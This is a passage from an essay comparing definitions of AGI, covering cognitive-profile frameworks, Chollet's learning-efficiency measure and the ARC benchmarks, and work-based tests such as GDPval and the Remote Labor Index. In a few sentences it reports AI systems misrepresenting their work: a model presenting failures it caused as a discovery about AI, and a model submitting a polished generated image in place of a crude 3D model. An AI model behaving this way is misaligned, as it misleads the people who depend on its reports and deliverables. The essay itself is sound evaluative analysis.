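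Equal weights don't make points for different abilities equivalent. Reynolds (2026) explains in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that putting two scores on the same scale doesn't show that a five-point rise is the same amount of improvement in both. Equal weights also don't give each ability the same influence over a ranking. If systems differ widely in mathematics and hardly at all in general knowledge, their mathematics scores will largely determine which ranks first.

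The definition is weaker on the pass mark, which does affect whether a system counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything the tests cover, which is more than having a college degree. But they report no scores for people, and many well-educated adults might score below 100%. If so, the test would be stricter than the definition it is meant to apply.

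### DeepMind's human yardstick

Burnell and colleagues object that existing tests of progress towards AGI lack robust comparisons with people, and that they miss parts of human cognition. The framework they published in March 2026 also has ten headings, but it draws on brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of the mind as well as on test scores. Eight of its faculties are building blocks:

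- perception
- generation, meaning the production of speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, meaning knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these abilities at once. Mathematics and reading are no longer separate categories. Speed isn't one either, because it depends partly on hardware, though Burnell and colleagues would measure it throughout.

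Under this approach, testers would first give the system private, independently audited tasks that each target a particular ability. The tasks should vary in format, because a system may do well or badly on one format for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. They should also range from tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI systems to tasks that challenge the most capable people. A large, representative sample of adults would then do the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the testers would calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

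Burnell and colleagues interpret three possible profiles. A system that falls below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample on each one and is likely to do well in many real settings. A system that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but they would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no sample captures everything that people can do. They considered requiring the top human score instead, but the uncertainty in an estimate of a maximum is hard to measure. They don't call any of the three profiles AGI. Falling clearly short on one faculty would show that a system lacks human generality, but no result in the protocol would prove that a system has it.

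Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is a demanding standard. Half of the sample is below the median on any one faculty, and if the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above it on all of them. People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, only one person in eleven would meet the standard. It is therefore higher than the standard that Shane Legg, who co-wrote the framework, proposes for "minimal AGI", which is matching a typical person. Percentiles can also exaggerate small differences. If nearly all adults get a task right 99 times out of 100, a system that gets it right 97 times will rank close to the bottom, though the gap may hardly matter in practice.

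The two frameworks could also lead to different assessments of a system's memory. Suppose a system keeps a diary, searches it, and correctly tells you the main conflict in last weekend's film. Hendrycks and colleagues use "capability contortions" for cases where a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness, such as loading a whole project into the text a model can attend to at once, or looking up facts the model can't reliably recall. They might give the diary little credit because they want to know whether the system has the underlying ability. Burnell and colleagues would measure how well the system keeps track of information over time, regardless of how its memory works.

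That seems the better rule for machines. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly object that long contexts take a lot of computation and fail on work lasting days or weeks, and that searching documents is no substitute for a memory that learns from experience. If they are right, sufficiently long and varied memory tasks should show it. If a system that relies on a diary passes all of those tasks, it is hard to see what it still lacks.

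When they published the framework, Burnell and colleagues thought the tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition had the largest gaps. DeepMind therefore held a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these five faculties. The contest ran from 17 March to 16 April 2026, and entrants could try their tests on leading models. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes entering two tests with a partner and winning a prize for the one on executive functions. The prizes were for designing tests, so somebody would still have to collect the human scores and arrange the audit to produce a profile of any model.

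### Whether a map of human minds fits machines

Short tests are informative about people because human abilities vary together. Before we interpret a machine's scores the same way, we should check that machines' abilities vary together in the same groups.

Language models' test scores seem to share some of the structure of human scores. In people, a single general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores across different tests. Ilić and Gignac looked for one in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. Reynolds reports that they found a strong general factor but couldn't interpret the four broad abilities they looked for beneath it. The general factor, which is the top layer of the human scheme, thus seems to have a counterpart in machines. But Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from the middle layer, so these results are awkward for them.

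Even the general factor may not be stable. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed scores from 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. On four benchmarks, one factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024. The figure was 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer calls the results preliminary, and the last group contained just four models, so the size of the drop could easily be due to chance.

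A large general factor doesn't have to reflect a shared ability, either. Later models tend to be better at everything, which makes all the scores rise together. After Krakauer removed this trend from a set of five benchmarks, the general factor fell from 90% to 77%. Scores can also rise together because models learn from much the same text and their developers aim at the same well-known tests.

Krakauer then removed the general factor to see which scores still went together. Competition mathematics went with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic went with writing code. CHC has a single broad ability for quantitative knowledge, so the two kinds of mathematics should have gone together. With 19 models, this is only suggestive. Krakauer also takes the mostly negative correlations among the remaining scores as a sign of specialisation, but that seems to be a mistake, because removing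 a factor that five tests share about equally forces the remaining correlations to average roughly −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found.

Tests designed for people can also rank machines in the wrong order. Reynolds describes work by Jung and colleagues, who ranked language models by their scores on human psychological tests and then by their behavior on matching tasks. The rankings didn't agree, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. This evidence is indirect because the tests concerned attitudes rather than abilities, but it shows that a test can score machines fairly consistently without measuring what it measures in people.

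Defenders of this view can reply that they use the list of human abilities as a checklist of what to test, without requiring machines to have human-like minds. Reynolds accepts this use of CHC, which stops testers from relying on one familiar kind of task. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, adds that a system can't pass by excelling at a favourable selection of abilities, because the theory fixes the range in advance. That is probably the best feature of the approach. But only the theory is independent of the AI debate, since AI researchers later chose how to adapt the tests and weight the scores. The comparison also notes that the definition doesn't specify whether a system must do things unasked or need only perform well when prompted.

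Using the list only as a checklist means that machines need far more testing than people do. It would be very odd for a person to transcribe speech perfectly but be unable to hear a rhyme, yet GPT-5 had this combination of scores. If success on one narrow ability is weak evidence of success on related ones, testers have to examine each ability separately.

Adding more abilities to the list won't solve this. Reynolds points out that a system that passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning may be generally capable, or it may be capable only when the format is familiar, the task is short and nothing changes during it. Both explanations fit the results equally well. To tell them apart, testers would have to vary those conditions, for example by giving the system a legal problem that lasts for weeks and whose facts change halfway through. Burnell and colleagues likewise say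 that cognitive tests can't replace trials of a system in the work it will actually do, and that researchers have yet to establish how far a weakness in each faculty affects performance in that work.

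## AGI as learning new skills as efficiently as people do

A profile of abilities records what a system can do when tested, but not how it acquired those abilities. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, thought the second mattered most. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task by building in the answers or supplying unlimited training data. Skill acquired this way is weak evidence of how the system would handle anything else.

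When a person plays chess well, we infer that they are intelligent, and we are usually right. Nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have learned it using abilities that also apply to many other tasks. A chess program may have got its skill from programmers who understood the game, in which case much of the intelligence was theirs. Chollet concludes that skill at a single task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to learn a broad range of new skills.

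He grants that skill is the right thing to measure if we only want the system to do the task as first specified. Someone who wants a chess opponent needn't care how it learned. His argument is about systems that have to cope with situations their builders didn't plan for, which surely includes anything we would call an AGI.

### The measure

Chollet's measure compares what a system had to work out for itself with what it was given. It uses three quantities, each expressed as a fraction of the length of the shortest program that performs a task well enough:

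- *Priors* (P) are the part of that program which the system in effect contains before training starts.
- *Experience* (E) is the relevant, new information the system receives in training. Repeating what it has already absorbed adds nothing, but information that it failed to absorb counts again each time it comes up.
- *Generalisation difficulty* (GD) is the part of the program that is still missing once we have both the untrained system and the simplest program that would have got everything right in training.

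Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. Suppose a system learns that the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". One of the simplest rules that fits is that everything above zero is true, but this rule fails if the next point, at −0.1, is also true. A longer program that stores both points and gives each new point the label of the nearer one classifies −0.1 correctly. The simplest rule that fits past data can leave out information needed for a new case.

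In simplified form, the measure is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [GD / (P + E)]

The full formula also weights each task by how much we value skill at it and averages over the training sequences that would bring the system to the required level.

Suppose three systems learn a new card game until they play equally well. The first needs ten hands. The second needs a hundred, because it keeps missing the point, and a programmer who knew the game wrote most of the third in advance. If each hand supplies 4% of the solution to a system that hasn't yet absorbed it, the results might look like this:

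| System | GD | P | E | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 0.14 |
| Mostly written in advance | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A test of skill would rank them equal, but on this measure the fast learner scores seven times as high as the slow one. The third system's built-in knowledge lowers its score by making the denominator larger and also by making the numerator smaller, because there was little left to work out.

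Somebody still has to choose the tasks to average over. Chollet regards general intelligence as a matter of degree within some range of tasks, and rejects "universal" intelligence as a goal. Like Goldfeder and colleagues, he thinks people are specialists, but unlike them he concludes that intelligence should be measured openly against the human range of tasks. In 2024 he and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests based on this idea. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

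One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the proposal, doubts that our broad notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. This is a weak objection to Chollet, who says he isn't offering the one true definition. In practice, nobody can calculate the measure for a real system, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task and nobody knows how much of a given solution a large language model already contains. Researchers therefore need a benchmark in place of the formula.

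### Puzzles that leave little to memorise

Chollet released the first such benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. It tries to limit the influence of priors and experience instead of measuring them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

A typical puzzle might show green outlines on a black background. In the second grid of each pair, yellow fills every closed outline, while any outline with a gap stays empty. The new grid might contain larger and odder outlines, two of which share a wall. Solving the puzzle requires some of what psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or soon after and which includes the concepts of objects, goals, small numbers, and inside and outside. It doesn't require language or general knowledge.

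ARC-AGI-2, which followed in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles combine rules. For example, the fill colour might depend on how many holes each shape has, with a small key in the corner matching colours to numbers. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first set and about 300 seconds for one from the second, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

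The first set of puzzles remained difficult for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model on the examples in the puzzle it is solving. OpenAI's o3 then scored 87.5% on a separate, semi-private set. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether that result showed intelligence in o3 or a weakness in the benchmark.

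The question was fair, because Chollet had attached a condition to tests of this kind. They are meant for test-takers that start with roughly the innate knowledge people have, and he advised against using them on systems that start with more. Today's language models start with vastly more, and some of it may be about the test. When the foundation checked Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, it supplied the grids as numbers and mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as the benchmark does. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the model had trained on plenty of ARC data. Keeping the real test items private doesn't solve the problem, because a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions. If developers have done this, they have used training data to gain skill at a test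 meant to make that impossible.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can take a few actions, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

The foundation wants to test four abilities. *Exploration* means gathering observations, perhaps by pressing a key and seeing a block slide until it hits a wall. *Modelling* means turning those observations into rules that predict what will happen next. *Goal-setting* means working out what to aim for, such as moving the block onto an outline of the same shape. *Planning and execution* means finding a route to that goal and changing it when something unexpected happens. Later levels combine what the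 player learned in earlier ones.

Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and the designers deliberately made these harder than the public ones and different in kind. They also checked the games for novelty. If a single program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

To calibrate the difficulty, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they played it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten testers solved each game, and a typical person might not be able to solve them all.

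The testers score each level by dividing a human baseline by the number of actions the system took and squaring the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets 25% for the level. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, so those who got stuck don't affect it. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15, so a system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

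This is much closer to Chollet's measure than a percentage of correct answers is, because the number of actions stands in for experience. But the score doesn't account for priors or for the amount of reasoning between actions. A system could write a million words of reasoning between two moves without lowering its score. The foundation acknowledges that it chose to combine data, time, computation and risk into a single number. That keeps comparisons simple, but a system that matches people in actions may still be far less efficient in other ways.

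### The 2026 results

At launch, the best model scored 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic also scored below 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

The foundation also holds an annual competition in which entries run offline on limited hardware. It released the 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that four teams had passed the 85% target on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%; the 2025 winner scored 24.03%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and that track's grand prize remains unclaimed.

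The jump from 24% to 91% partly reflects the competition's tight limits. The 2025 winner spent about $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By December 2025, the startup Poetiq had used a commercial model to reach 75% on the public puzzles for just under $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Much of the change in 2026 was a fall in the cost of high scores.

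It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the systems. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Several copies of an open model write and test programs that might solve a puzzle, and another process inspects and revises their answers. For the games, the agents keep files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. People made the design and training choices with this benchmark in mind, and Frieder attributes the result to many of these choices complementing each other, none of them decisive.

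The foundation has found that such tailoring may not carry over even to similar games. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another, the same model scored 0% with or without the harness. The competition results are good evidence that people can now build cheap systems that solve nearly all puzzles of a known type, but much weaker evidence that any of these systems could learn an arbitrary skill.

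A less prominent result may be more interesting under Chollet's measure. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. A model that small can't have had much general knowledge to apply to the puzzles, though the score doesn't show how many practice puzzles it needed.

### Moving the goalposts

The foundation says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. It looks for something that people learn easily and AI systems don't, builds a benchmark around it, and replaces the benchmark once systems catch up. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test what it calls the invention gap, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones.

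One objection to this definition is that it moves the goalposts, so that no system could ever meet it. In an older version of this complaint, the historian Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics said it wasn't really thinking. Chollet replied that the complaint confuses the process of intelligence with its products. A chess program is a product of its programmers' intelligence, so critics who declined to call it intelligent were not changing their standard.

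The foundation can make a similar reply about its benchmarks. Its definition of AGI has stayed the same while the tests have changed, and each test is meant to expose systems that don't meet it. Passing a test removes one reason for doubt, but others may remain. This reasoning seems logically sound, and Shane Legg's proposed search for failures works in much the same way.

We shouldn't read a low score at a benchmark's launch as a measure of how far away AGI is, because the designers look for tasks that current systems do badly. In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the possibility that the ARC-AGI-3 results might be a temporary artefact that better memory would remove. Less than two months later, Astra's score suggested that they largely were.

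The approach also needs a rule for deciding when the gap has closed. A natural one would be that capable designers, after a serious and public effort, can't find anything that ordinary people pick up quickly and the best systems don't. That makes the human testing essential. ARC-AGI-4 will be a fair test of the old definition if ten members of the public try each task and some of them succeed. But if the tasks need originality that few people ever show, the foundation will have changed the definition as well as the benchmark.

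In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation wrote that machines capable of paradigm-shifting innovation were "still well outside our reach". By December it was citing AI proofs of famous open problems, including one of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. According to Faisal, the foundation said these proofs showed that AI can exhaustively work through problems once somebody has formalised them. That may be accurate, but very few people could have produced such a proof by any method.

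### AGI as an artificial scientist

Michael Timothy Bennett's *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) makes discovery part of the definition, treating intelligence as adaptation and AGI as an "artificial scientist". This is close to Chollet's idea, since a scientist also faces a world that comes without instructions, has to decide what to try, and can usually run only a limited number of experiments. Nobody can train a system on the answers to open questions, so this kind of skill is harder to get by training on more data.

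Most people are not scientists, so a machine that could learn any ordinary job in a week but never discovered anything would meet the foundation's definition and might fail Bennett's. How hard it is to meet Bennett's standard depends on how much of a scientist's work the machine has to do. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes an AI scientist as a system that combines the whole cycle, from forming hypotheses to designing and running experiments and revising theories, with a stated degree of autonomy. According to the paper, human scientists are still better at several parts of this, including the tacit side of experimental work and telling important questions from tractable ones. On that account, a system that proves a theorem someone else chose has done only part of a scientist's job.

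## AGI as doing most economically valuable work

On the economic view, a system is AGI if it can do most of the work people do for pay, regardless of how it acquired its skills. Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed a test along these lines in 2005, and OpenAI later included a similar idea in its Charter, a statement of the company's principles.

### Nilsson's test and OpenAI's Charter

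Nilsson's article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do. Nilsson would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. He wanted researchers to build general-purpose systems that people could teach, much as they teach new employees, rather than a special machine for each job.

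OpenAI's 2018 Charter uses the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This resembles Nilsson's test with a pass mark of one half, but it differs in several other ways and leaves much unspecified.

*Highly autonomous* rules out a system that works well only while a person divides the job into steps and corrects each one. The Charter doesn't specify how much supervision is acceptable, but allowing none would be too strict, since human employees have managers.

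The Charter's "outperform humans" is a stricter standard than Nilsson's "acceptably". Software that translated contracts exactly as well as a professional, at a hundredth of the price, would meet Nilsson's standard, but it would meet the Charter's only if performance includes cost. The Charter doesn't specify whether it does, or whether "humans" means average workers or the best in each trade.

*Most* means more than half, but it is unclear what total the half refers to. *Economically valuable work* might cover only paid work, or also unpaid cooking and childcare at home. The phrase doesn't exclude physical work.

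OpenAI hasn't always used this definition. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system might meet that description and still be too unreliable to use for most jobs.

### Why work might be the right threshold

People who pay for work have a reason to check it. A benchmark designer who marks too generously loses very little, but a client who accepts a bad floor plan may end up with a wall in the wrong place. Thousands of employers check work at their own expense, with different standards and no stake in the AI developer's reputation. Together, their checks are close to the independent check that the most demanding definition of AGI requires, and they don't require a new institution.

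The range of tasks is also hard to rig, because AI researchers didn't choose it. Machines that could do most paid work would change society whether or not they understood anything, because they would put wages, tax revenue and employees' bargaining power at risk. A government preparing for that would learn more from a list of jobs that machines can do than from their scores on working memory tests.

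Buyers can't always tell whether work is good. A patient can't easily judge a diagnosis, and a client may discover a flaw in a contract only years later. Employers may also hand work over to a system that doesn't outperform anyone, if its work is good enough for the price. If the social effects of AI are the reason for choosing this definition, Nilsson's "acceptably" seems a better standard than the Charter's "outperform".

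### GDPval

Waiting for employers to decide takes time, so researchers have built tests from paid work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US economic output. It includes the occupations in each sector with the largest total pay, provided that at least 60% of the occupation's tasks are digital. These 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote that meets World Health Organization standards. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

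Other professionals from the same occupation graded a subset of 220 tasks by comparing a person's work with a model's, without labels, and picking the better one or declaring a tie. Each comparison took over an hour. The graders may sometimes have guessed which was which, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By February 2026 the top score was 74%, from GPT-5.2 Pro, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a report from the research organisation Epoch AI. These scores include ties, and a tie is not outperformance. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons outright and tied 14%. Another version of GPT-5.2 scored 71%, with 50% wins and 21% ties, so it outperformed the professionals on half of the tasks,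 just short of "most".

GDPval is less informative about autonomy, because each task comes with full instructions and the necessary files. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

They also calculated what checking costs. Suppose an expert gives a task to a model, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. Let M be the time the model takes, R the time for checking, H the time for doing the task by hand, and w the chance that the model's work is good enough. The expected time is:

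M + R + (1 − w)H

On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes (M) and won 39% of its comparisons (w), so the total was 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Although the model was 90 times as fast as the expert, trying it first made the expert only 1.12 times as fast. Trying the model first saves time only if w is above (M + R)/H, which is about 28% here.

This calculation slightly underrates the model, because it counts ties as failures and assumes that nobody checks human work. It also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing entries as catastrophic. They most often rated losing entries "acceptable but subpar", and many businesses would accept work of that quality at a low enough price.

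### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used finished projects instead of newly written tasks. They paid freelancers, mostly on Upwork, an average of $41 for copies of past work, and added a few projects from elsewhere. The 240 projects include product animations, floor plans and musical arrangements. Each comes with the brief, the input files and the professional's final product. The original work took 29 hours and cost $633 on average, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200.

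Three evaluators compare the AI system's work with the professional's. The system succeeds if a majority think that its work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. In the first results, the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Many failures were basic, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that the best result by July 2026 was 15.8%, from Anthropic's Fable 5. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The improvement came from changes in the test setup as well as better models. The earlier systems had one hour and $30 per project, while the newer ones had up to 24 hours, a second AI agent that criticised drafts, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. If Fable 5 spent its full budget on every attempt, each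 acceptable project would cost about $950 including failures, more than the professionals charged on average.

The evaluators' work is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human judgments of older models, but it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, nearly three times the human evaluators' score. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was crude and untextured. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice this.

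In February 2026 the top score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks are meant to measure economically valuable work, but GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index consists mostly of long projects with visual or audio output. Neither score measures the share of the economy's work that AI can do. Brand and Burnham add that even perfect scores wouldn't show that AI can replace whole digital professions, because the tasks are self-contained, with no changes to the brief midway and no colleagues to consult. They expect high scores to mean that people spend more of their time delegating and checking.

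### Longer projects and real employers

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects longer digital projects from more than 250 professionals in 55 fields, who submitted work that had taken them days or weeks. A program marks most of the results, usually by comparing them with files hidden from the system being tested. Only 150 of the 1,490 tasks are public. In the first results, the strongest combination of model and software, Codex with GPT-5.5, passed fewer than half of the easiest tasks and under 10% of the hardest. The average across combinations on the hardest tasks was below 1%.

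Automatic marking limits what the exam can include. Sun and colleagues reject the task "design a role-playing game" because there is no right answer to compare with, but they accept a task to reproduce an existing game. This restriction makes the results easier to trust, but it excludes work where much of the value lies in deciding what to make.

Reported scores on this exam rose quickly, but they were not all calculated the same way. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported 75.8% on a 122-task version, according to LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam*. That figure is an average of partial marks, while the earlier scores were the percentage of tasks passed in full. A system could earn three-quarters of the marks on every task without finishing any of them.

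Epoch AI found this pattern when it tried AI on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but the work on every task would still have needed revision or been unacceptable from an employee. In a pilot experiment, for example, one model set a length limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a discovery about AI. However, Fable 5.1 made basic charts so reliably that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered a later round that added those two models, and found that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees. These results come from a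 single, unusual workplace, but they are based on work that Epoch actually needs.

An owner can also hand an entire business over to a model. In spring 2025 Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, while people from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, restocked the shelves. The model chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers. Anthropic reported that the model failed to take up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave discounts when customers pressed for them. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that newer models with better tools had largely stopped losing money.

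Profit is hard to dispute, but the shop's profit depended partly on its customers, most of whom worked for Anthropic and some of whom enjoyed tricking the AI that ran the shop. Profit also depends on luck, prices and competition, which is a problem for any financial definition of AGI, including the $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once agreed on.

### Most of what?

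Even with perfect test results, we couldn't apply the Charter's definition without deciding what to count. Imagine a town of 100 workers, each of whom works 40 hours a week, and an AI system that outperforms them at some of their tasks:

| Occupation | Workers | Hourly pay | Tasks in the job | Tasks the system does better | Share of working hours those tasks take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carers | 60 | $20 | 10 | 2 | 10% |
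| Accountants | 30 | $50 | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Lawyers | 10 | $100 | 20 | 15 | 80% |

The system's share of the town's work depends on the count:

- *Tasks:* 35 of 50, or 70%
- *Wages:* $90,800 of $148,000 a week, or 61%
- *Hours:* 1,640 of 4,000 a week, or 41%
- *Whole jobs:* none

By tasks or wages, the system does most of the work and is an AGI. By hours or whole jobs, it isn't.

Measured results also depend on whether work is counted by tasks, dollar value or hours. In the first Remote Labor Index results, GPT-5 completed fewer projects than Grok 4 (1.7% against 2.1%), but the projects it completed were worth more ($1,180 against $858). The difference in completions was about one project, which is little evidence about the two models, but it shows that their order can change with the measure. On GDPval, the most valuable task is worth about $32,000, or 6% of the total value of all 1,320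 tasks. Models also won more often on GDPval's shorter tasks, so weighting the tasks by hours would have lowered their scores. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates didn't fall as projects got longer, so there is no general rule for converting one count into another.

Counting hours can mislead too. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its coding agents log 3.1 workdays for every human workday, or about three-quarters of the combined total (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself*). But the agents may be doing a lot of work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

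None of the four counts is clearly right. The number of tasks depends on how finely someone divides up a job, and wages depend on the labour market. Human working hours, measured before AI took over any of the work, avoid both problems, but they don't show whether the remaining 10% of a job still keeps a person employed. Anyone who claims a system meets the Charter's definition should probably report both hours and whole jobs.

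Which work is counted matters as much as how much of it an AI can do. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers only intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI on that basis. Mollick points out that this excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) found that existing tests of AI agents include too little management and legal work, given the importance of those fields.

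Some test designers don't want a representative sample. *JobBench* (2026) favours tasks that workers would like to hand over. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that tests of the most advanced models should concentrate on fields where those models will matter most, such as chip design. Their test therefore leaves out government and real estate. These choices are sensible for other purposes, but no score on such a test could show that a system does most economically valuable work. Agents' Last Exam covers more fields, but *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, notes that Agents' Last Exam doesn't give the human hours or price for each task. Without those figures, nobody can convert its pass rate into a share of hours or wages.

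### Pay, use and ability

Pay reflects scarcity as well as difficulty. If a shortage of carers doubled their pay to $40 an hour, the AI system's share of the town's wages would fall from 61% to 49%, and by that measure it would no longer be an AGI, even though the system itself had not changed.

A system could stop qualifying as AGI because it lowers wages for the work it can do. Suppose that competition from the system cuts accountants' pay to $20 an hour and lawyers' to $40, while carers still earn $20. The system's share of wages then drops to 45%. Using wages from before the system arrived would solve this, but the work itself also changes, so a fixed list of work will gradually become outdated. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets.

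Low use of AI doesn't prove low ability. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread because laws, habits and procedures had to change first. People may also use AI for a task while doing the difficult parts themselves, so high use doesn't prove ability either. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) therefore tests agents directly on the kinds of task that people bring to AI.

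This weakens the best argument for the economic definition. Employers' checks are valuable because employers risk their own money on real work, but the results come late and depend on much besides ability. Benchmarks measure ability sooner, but they are less realistic and put much less money at risk. Trials like Epoch's are a reasonable compromise, and they would be more persuasive if hundreds of employers in different industries ran them.

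Another difficulty is that the Charter refers to "systems", in the plural. A thousand narrow programs, each built for one occupation, could together outperform people at most work. They might transform the economy as much as a single general system would, even though none could do anything outside its own occupation.

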